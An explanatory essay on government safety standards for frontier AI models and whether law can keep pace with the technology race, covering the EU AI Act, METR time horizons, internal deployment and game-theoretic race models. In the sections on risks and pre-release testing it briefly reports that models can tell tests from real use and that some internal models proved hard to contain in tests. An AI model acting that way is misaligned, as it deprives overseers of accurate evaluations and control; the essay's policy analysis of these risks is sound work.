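# Government safety standards for general-purpose AI models, and whether regulation can keep pace with a technology race

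## General-purpose models and what a government standard is

Government safety standards for general-purpose AI models are requirements that a state sets or adopts for the companies that build these models, and backs with penalties. A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform a wide range of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions, and that other firms can build into many products. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest models and compete to release the next ones first. Governments have begun to turn some of these companies' safety practices into legal duties. A common objection is that this is futile because laws take years to write and the models change within months.

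Developers train narrow AI, such as a chess program or a system that ranks search results, for the task it will perform. A general-purpose model instead learns patterns from an enormous mixture of text, images and other data. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) attributes the model's range to the internal representation it forms during training, which it can apply to tasks it was not specifically trained for. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* likewise bases its legal definition on generality and on how easily other firms can integrate the model into their own systems. A developer therefore cannot give a regulator a complete list of the model's uses.

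A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses the label once enough others overtake it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that producing frontier systems costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms do so.

### From training to products

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed it to the model, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They then combine the model with other software, such as content filters, web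 access and a chat window, to make an AI system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. Finally, developers deploy the system, and they monitor and update it for as long as people use it.

Deployment often begins inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a prototype, the system is already doing useful work. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards and far wider permissions than public ones. For example, an internal research system may read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. When a company sells a product, users complain, journalists test it and rivals analyse it. Internal use produces none of this information, so a government learns only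 what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in existence, internally for six weeks before announcing it publicly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs during training suggested that it would be unusually capable, and the company for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and would offer it only to partner organisations for defensive security work.

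In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

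A company can release a model through an online service, which lets the company watch for misuse and cut off customers. It can also publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download and alter the model, and the company cannot recall it. In both cases, other firms build on the model. One may adapt it for hospitals and another for banks. These firms may not know how the developer trained or tested the model.

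### Why no single regulator has the whole problem

Most safety regulators cover a particular product or activity, such as medicines, aircraft or banking. General-purpose models fit this division badly, as health care shows. In the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which helps users understand test results and prepare for appointments, and marketed it as something other than a diagnostic tool. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) treats this as a plausible attempt to stay outside the definition of a medical device, and argues that a manufacturer's own description is not enough to escape regulation. Users also decide for themselves what to use a general chatbot for, including help with their troubles. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital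 Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that chatbots regularly function as mental health tools, however their developers label them.

Even if the medical regulator takes charge of the health product, it still has to deal with the underlying model. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, has noted that some products rely on foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, which change rapidly and may not themselves be medical devices. A firm that sells a medical application can test and withdraw it, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. A fault in the model can also affect hospitals, banks and schools at once, and each regulator will see only the damage in its own sector.

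The British government had chosen to leave AI to its existing regulators, but in 2024 it conceded that highly capable general-purpose systems challenged that choice because they cut across regulators' remits, as Computer Weekly reported. A medical agency is still better placed than any AI agency to judge whether a diagnostic tool harms patients. But the gravest risks of frontier models often involve no regulated product, as when a model explains how to culture a pathogen or damages its own developer's computers.

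### The risks that the rules address

Four dangers recur in safety standards for frontier models. Fraud, discrimination and job losses matter too, but other areas of law deal with most of them.

Biological weapons come first in many companies' safety plans. Models can supply information about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Nobody has established how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders would-be attackers.

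The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Defenders need the same skill to repair the flaws, so a rule that suppressed it altogether would also hinder them.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities. The people who spoke to Mills a year later described internal models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Outsiders cannot see those models, so they cannot check these anonymous accounts.

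Automated AI research is the use of models to build better models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that, by the company's account, made the training of its own underlying models more efficient. The practice has grown quickly. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) for every human workday. Anthropic's danger threshold for this risk is a model that compresses two years of progress into one. The company concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Unlike the other three risks, automated research need not hurt anyone directly, but it shortens the time everyone else has to deal with them.

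### Four kinds of requirement

A government that wants to reduce these risks can impose several kinds of requirement, of which disclosure is the mildest. A disclosure rule might oblige a developer to publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities whenever it releases a model, but the developer would still decide what to build and when to sell it. Disclosure rules can also cover models that a company uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) sorts what a company could report about such use into the model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and overall governance. Some of this information would help thieves or competitors, so companies may have to give it to a regulator in confidence.

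A risk-management requirement obliges the developer to run a process for identifying, measuring and reducing dangers, with named people responsible for it. Many companies' own plans contain "if-then" commitments, and a government could make such commitments compulsory. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the developer must strengthen its security and monitor use in real time. It matters who sets the threshold, because if the developer does, the law enforces only the company's own view of acceptable risk.

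A rule on testing before release bars a developer from putting a model on the market until somebody has examined it. For example, an independent laboratory might spend a month trying to make the model carry out a cyberattack, and the developer could sell it only if the laboratory found the safeguards adequate. A rule that only requires the developer to run the test and file the result is much weaker, and is close to a disclosure rule. Even the strict version has two known gaps. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous capability, and the rule does not cover how the model is used before release. It would have first applied to Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

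A limit on development applies earlier still. A government could forbid companies to start a training run above a certain size without a permit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation", in which the state must clear a product for development, production and marketing, and draws on examples from aviation, medicines and nuclear power. A company needs one permit to build a nuclear reactor, for instance, and another to operate it. Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a stated level, before development starts. The difficulty is that a model can't be tested before it exists, so the argument would have to rest on forecasts and on the developer's precautions.

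A state may well have one of these requirements without the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments separately on approval or licensing, compulsory mitigation, and arrangements for suspension or withdrawal. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a power to order a model off the market in the most serious cases. Such a power limits deployment but leaves the developer free to continue training.

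### Statutes, regulations, technical standards and pledges

The same requirement can appear in a statute, a regulation or a technical standard, which differ greatly in legal force. A legislature passes a statute, which usually states a duty in general terms, such as that a developer must test its model for dangerous capabilities before selling it. An agency then uses powers granted by the statute to write a regulation, which specifies which models and capabilities the duty covers and when it takes effect. (In the European Union, a Regulation is itself a law, directly binding in every member state, and the AI Act is one.) A technical standard specifies the method, such as how many attempts the testers make, what tools they give the model and how they score the answers. Engineers, many of them from the companies concerned, usually write these standards in specialised bodies, and nobody has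 to follow one until a law or a contract requires it.

A voluntary pledge is a company's own promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. A developer that breaks such a promise may lose customers or staff, but it pays no fine.

Lawyers call binding rules hard law, and pledges, codes and guidelines soft law. Soft law can still matter when it accompanies hard law. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, for instance, are not legally binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will guide its enforcement. A company that ignores them takes a legal risk that it would not take by ignoring a pledge with no statute behind it.

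There is disagreement about how binding the rules for frontier AI should be. Bullock (2026) describes one camp that would have government enforce existing laws and otherwise rely on soft tools such as voluntary standard-setting, and another that would restrict the development of frontier models until developers prove them safe. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* argues that companies have the awareness and goodwill but need a binding standard that they cannot negotiate down when a rival pulls ahead. That reasoning works for companies under one government, but less well if the government is itself a competitor.

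### Who is racing, and what keeping pace means

Companies race for customers and investment. A developer that delays a model for further tests may lose sales to a less careful one. Being first also benefits a company before it sells anything, because it can use the new model in its own work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, wrote in September 2026 that early access to the Astra model had let the team bring some plans forward by six months, as Liberty records. States race for economic advantage and security, and may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow their own companies if they believe other countries will not do the same.

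Legislatures will never match model releases one for one, but they do not need to, since a rule passed this year can cover a model released three years from now if its terms still fit. A more useful measure of whether regulation is keeping pace with this race is the time between a developer first having a model with a dangerous capability and the government having an enforceable requirement that addresses it, with someone outside the company able to check compliance. Regulation has kept pace if the requirement is in place before the model exists. Otherwise, the public depends on the developer's own restraint until it is.

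The starting date depends on the risk. If the risk is that outsiders will misuse a model to make a weapon, the starting date is when they can first get access to it, through release or theft. For loss of control and automated research, it is when internal use begins. The same law can therefore be early for biological weapons but late for automated research.

Measuring the interval is hard. Only the companies know when internal use began, and tests show only roughly what a model can do. The most common general measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures competence, mainly in software, and is only an indirect measure of danger. The later date can also mislead. A statute may be in force while the agency has no staff who can understand a safety report, or the statute may select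 models by the computation used to train them when their newest abilities have other sources. The shortest interval is also not always the best. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm.

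## Why law falls behind technology

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes, who writes about business and technology, put it this way in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". On this view, the gap grows every year even if lawmaking doesn't slow down. Downes mostly welcomed the gap because it leaves inventors free to work. Some legal scholars think the problem is worse because lawmaking has slowed down: legislatures deadlock, agencies take longer over each rule, and courts can take years to decide a case. They expect old rules to keep governing technologies their drafters never had in mind, and some new technologies to escape oversight altogether.

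David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and households have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and it is distinct from the pacing problem, although writers on technology policy often treat them as the same. Faster legislation would solve only the pacing problem. Even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would have to choose between acting before it could foresee the harm and waiting until the technology was hard to change.

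How soon a model reaches the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is hard to control, depends on how its developer releases it. A developer can switch off an online service, though this will hurt customers who have built products on it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, that stage begins on the day of release, because the developer cannot recall the copies people download.

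The evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report* is Collingridge's problem applied to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined this dilemma with the argument about speed. He wrote that models could hardly program four years earlier but produced most of the leading developers' software by 2026, while Congress can take several years to pass one law. He thought governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. The rules would bind Amodei's company, which might also gain if its rivals found them harder to meet. His choice of remedy therefore deserves some suspicion, but his claim about timing is easier to check.

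### Where the time goes

Before a government can enforce a rule, it has to notice a danger, agree to act, pass a law, write the detailed rules, defend them in court and hire staff. Delay at any stage is useful if it improves the rule or protects someone from a bad one, but some delays do neither, such as when a bill waits months for an unrelated budget dispute to end.

Governments tend to notice new capabilities late because developers see them first. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Rapid growth also looks unimpressive at the start. Amodei recalls that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. Some hesitation is healthy, since a government that legislated in response to every alarm would spend much of its effort on dangers that never appeared.

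Once legislators accept that a danger exists, they still have to agree on whether it needs a law, who should pay and which body should be in charge. Companies lobby, and the people a rule would protect may not know they need it. Legislators agree sooner after a visible harm or a near miss. Amodei found most policymakers hard to convince for years, but he thinks Mythos Preview's skill at hacking made the risks undeniable. He also grants that governments are often slow for good reason, because they hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

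Legislation is slow by design. Hearings and amendments take time, but they expose mistakes, and a law with support from several parties is harder for the next government to repeal. A bill usually has to pass through committees and, in the United States and the EU, two separate bodies of lawmakers. An American bill that does not pass within a two-year Congress lapses and must be reintroduced.

Statutes leave most technical details to agencies and standards bodies. An American agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and responds to the significant ones in writing. This procedure catches errors, because outsiders often know things that the agency does not. But judges can strike down a rule if they find its reasoning inadequate, so agencies assemble enormous records before they publish anything. Administrative lawyers call the resulting slowdown ossification. An agency that has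 spent years on a rule is also reluctant to reopen it when the technology changes.

Court cases protect companies from agencies that exceed their powers, and they settle what vague legal terms mean. How much delay they cause depends largely on whether the disputed activity or rule can continue during the case. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting because they feared it could destroy the earth. The court refused to block it while the case was pending, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

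An agency also needs people who can read a developer's test results and see what is missing. Such people are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Recruitment can overlap with the earlier stages, but only if funding arrives before the agency's duties begin.

Enforcement is slow because the accused company has a right to see the case against it, reply and appeal. By the time a fine is final, the developer may have replaced the model twice. This delay is a serious problem mainly when a model is dangerous now, since the prospect of a fine still deters ordinary breaches. Many product-safety laws therefore let a regulator take a product off sale before hearing the full argument.

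### The EU AI Act as a timed case

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended use. Hiring and credit scoring, for example, were high-risk uses subject to strict rules. A model with no particular intended use did not fit this scheme properly. Member states added general-purpose systems to their version of the text in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models, and negotiators did not reach a deal until December.

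| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree a text that includes general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin | 52 |
| August 2026 | The AI Office gains power to enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems begin (originally August 2026) | 80 |
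| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products begin (originally August 2027) | 88 |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models became enforceable 45 months after the release of ChatGPT. Reaching a political agreement took 13 of those months, and finishing, voting on and publishing the text took another eight. The remaining 24 were a transition period that legislators deliberately wrote into the law, so more than half of the delay came after the Act was in force and had nothing to do with deadlock. Critics of the EU would choose the figure of 64 months, which counts from the 2021 proposal, but that proposal hardly dealt with these models.

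The transition did some good. Independent experts used the first year to draft a code of practice on how developers can comply. It was due by May 2025 and came out in July, about three weeks before the duties began. The second year gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, time to prepare. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a new lead scientific adviser, confidential channels for whistleblowers, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. If the AI Office had received its full powers in August 2025, it would have had fewer people able to use them. The Commission acknowledges that enforcing the parts of the Act that national authorities police still depends on member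 states choosing and funding those authorities.

The postponement in the last two rows came from the AI Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Engineers had not finished the technical standards, so companies would have had to comply without an agreed way of showing that they did. The delay is 16 months for most high-risk systems and 12 months for those inside regulated products such as medical devices. It does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which began on time.

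The same amending law also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission says the ban starts on 2 December 2026, about a year after the first proposal for the Omnibus. A ban on something that is easy to describe and that hardly anyone will defend can evidently take effect much faster than a duty that needs a technical standard.

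The lag may be short for a particular model if legislators wrote the rules before the model existed. When Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally in February 2026, the Act's duties on model providers had applied for more than six months, and the AI Office could enforce them a little over five months later. If those duties cover a model that only its developer uses, the gap between the dangerous capability and an enforceable rule was about five months.

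### What a doubling time implies

Most people who debate whether law can keep pace with AI measure how fast models improve by the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

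A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

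Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on where the measurement starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

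If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a legal process that lasts *T* months spans *T/d* doublings. The horizon at the end is therefore larger than at the beginning by a factor of

2^(*T/d*).

In a process that takes 24 months, the November rate produces 6.7 doublings, or roughly a 100-fold increase. The older rate of one doubling every seven months produces 3.4, or roughly an 11-fold increase.

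| Length of legal process | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months (131 days) | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 48 | 100 |
| 48 months | 116 | 2,300 | 10,000 |

Halving the length of the process reduces the factor to its square root, so a cut from 24 months to 12 lowers it from 100 to 10. If legislators want the horizon to grow no more than fourfold while they deliberate, they have to finish within two doublings, which is about seven months at the November rate and 14 at the older one.

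AI models became much more capable while the EU was passing the AI Act and bringing it into force. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, while the European Parliament was still settling its position on the Act. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning it had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert that long. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and its horizon was 320 minutes, about 90 times as long.

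In the 48-month row, the formula multiplies 27 hours by ten thousand to get about 135 working years, and nobody has tested whether the trend holds for tasks anywhere near that long. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but progress might slow if companies run short of chips or money, or quicken if models speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions another METR study, from November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

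The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the recorded human times were as large as the differences between people. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. At that point METR had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

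### Why a hundredfold horizon is not a hundredfold risk

Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 40 hours. In a simple version of METR's curve, a model with horizon *h* has an *h*/(*h* + *t*) chance of completing a task of length *t*. (The real curves are steeper for some models and flatter for others.) A model with a 24-minute horizon would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. If its horizon grew a hundredfold, to 40 hours, its chance would rise to 50 per cent. Another hundredfold increase would only double the chance, to 99 per cent. The same growth can therefore change the danger from a project enormously or very little, depending on the project's length relative to the starting horizon.

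Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were almost no harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

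METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program that can score the result. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, but METR rated newer models as borderline above the bar on such tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

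Figures from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with the length of tasks that OpenAI's and Google's models could complete at 80 per cent reliability in their own companies' work. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is good evidence against forecasts that models will soon run year-long research projects. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an intruder can fail hundreds of times and needs to get in only once.

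A disaster takes more than a capable model. Someone must want to cause it and get past the developer's safeguards, and may also need materials and a laboratory. The doubling calculation is best read as a measure of how much a rule's drafters have to foresee. A general duty to test for dangerous capabilities remains nearly as useful after horizons grow a hundredfold, but a list of specific tests may be useless by then.

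### Whether law has to keep up

The idea of a race between law and technology has critics too. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, points out that lawyers made the same complaint about railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet, and seldom asked why it seemed apt. The metaphor treats law and technology as two objects, each at a measurable stage of progress. Yet nobody thinks legislators were late because they had no railway law before railways could be built. She also notes that most inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response.

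Bennett Moses distinguishes four legal problems that can arise when a technology makes new conduct possible. The conduct may need a new law, such as one requiring tests of frontier models. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies, such as whether a health chatbot is a medical device. An existing rule may cover too much or too little. For example, a rule that takes effect when a company sells a model will miss the months of internal use before the sale. Finally, the reason for a rule may no longer hold. If officials left a laboratory material uncontrolled because only experts could misuse it, that reason fails once a model can guide a novice.

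A legislature has to start from nothing only when a wholly new law is needed. Courts can often settle what an unclear law means, and an agency with broad powers can correct a rule that covers too little. Bennett Moses therefore doubts that careful drafting alone will keep statutes current, and puts more weight on the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that maintain the law after it passes. This makes a statute's age a poor guide to how well the law deals with general-purpose models. A country with an old statute and a competent agency may regulate them better than one with a new statute that nobody can amend.

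A great deal of general law already applies to AI. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank commits the same offence as one who does it by hand. Fraud, negligence and consumer protection law cover AI companies without mentioning AI, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer some reason to be careful when it releases a model. But this law offers weak protection against the gravest risks, because most of it applies only after harm has occurred, by punishing somebody or making them pay, and no company could pay for an epidemic. Negligence also depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, which is hard for a judge to decide when only a handful of companies build these models and their practices change every few months.

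There is also a case for deliberately delaying detailed rules. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become capable of helping to make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Detailed rules written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company instead backed disclosure laws, because it expected disclosure to provide the evidence for more precise rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought that evidence had arrived, and he called for compulsory testing.

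Waiting of this kind is sensible if two conditions hold. First, someone must collect information in the meantime, or the government will know little more in two years than it does today. Second, society must be able to absorb any harm that occurs during the wait, which is true of bad tax advice from a chatbot but not of an engineered pathogen. The argument for patience is therefore much stronger for most uses of AI than for the few dangers that frontier rules address. It can justify the time officials spend recruiting evaluators and trying out tests, because that work yields information, but not the time lost while a bill is stalled.

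Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. The idea follows the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. A hospital that buys a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its insurers. If they are right, the doubling time of a benchmark is the wrong measure of how quickly most legislation must change, and regulators of medicine, schools or employment have years to watch and adjust.

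Medicine also shows that regulation can be slow without falling behind technology. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and worries that AI will produce more candidates than the agencies can handle. But drug law is not outpaced, because a new drug cannot go on sale until the regulator has approved it. Delay keeps a possibly useful medicine from patients, whereas it leaves the public unprotected where companies may release a product unless a law forbids it. Part of what people call the pacing problem therefore results from whether a country requires approval before release.

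The point about adoption is weakest for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. One group of criminals with a capable model can attack thousands of computers without waiting for hospitals or ministries to reorganise. Automated AI research is harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research, so the need for human researchers may continue to limit progress there for some time. But OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its research suggests that AI developers adopt their own products faster than anyone else, and they have strong reasons to remove whatever slows them down.

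## How a race changes the incentive to be safe

A company may know what precautions its next model needs and still skip them, because the delay would let a rival get ahead. Economists analyse this problem with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A simple numerical example with two firms shows how the problem arises.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms, A and B, are building similar models, and whichever leads the market will earn 100. Each firm can be careful or fast. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each fast firm also adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that would leave both firms with nothing. The table gives each firm's expected earnings, with A's first.

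| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| A is fast | 64, 16 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A can expect 50 from being careful and 64 from being fast, because being fast gives A an 80 per cent chance of winning the prize and there is an 80 per cent chance that no catastrophe destroys the prize. If B is fast, A can expect 16 from being careful and 30 from being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both choose to be fast and can expect 30 each, although each could have expected 50 if both had been careful.

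Firms in this game gain from going fast because they are competing for the prize. When A alone goes fast, 30 of expected winnings move from B to A. The danger should discourage A, but the firms share it. A's speed destroys 20 of expected value, of which A loses only 16 and B loses 4. A catastrophe would also harm the public, and neither firm's earnings reflect that harm.

Each firm gains 14 more by going fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty of more than 14 for going fast makes both firms careful. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that break the rule, the fine must exceed 28. The government also has to collect it before any catastrophe, because a firm that has lost everything cannot pay.

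A rule that binds both firms to the same speed leaves only two possible outcomes, 50 each or 30 each, and both firms prefer 50. A firm may therefore sincerely support a law that requires precautions it would not take alone. The rule still needs enforcement, because either firm would gain 14 by secretly breaking it.

If each fast firm added more than 37.5 points of danger, each firm would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did, and the race would stop without any rule. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the usual label for the AI race and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. In this game, whether the label fits does depend on that estimate. But firms may disagree about the danger, and one that underestimates it will still go fast and expose everyone else to it.

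Experimenters have tested a related game on people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules. A company advances one step per round if it plays safe and one and a half if it does not. The race ends at a random point after at least five rounds, and the leader takes a prize. Unsafe choices raise the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, while a higher level of risk had a small and statistically uncertain effect. Players cut corners even though the risk of each unsafe choice fell only on the player who made it.

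### More teams and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

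The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

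*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas for the three states of knowledge give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

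Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because some teams learn that they have reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

Both patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, full openness can be safer than private knowledge. More teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

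### When firms can watch and respond

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react, so these results may not count against disclosure laws, which tell rivals about each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, but only when the stronger firm's model is ahead of this knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own model improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's model improves.

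Whether the firms race or show restraint depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race from the point where safety knowledge just covers the models. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. Between these values, either restraint or racing can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

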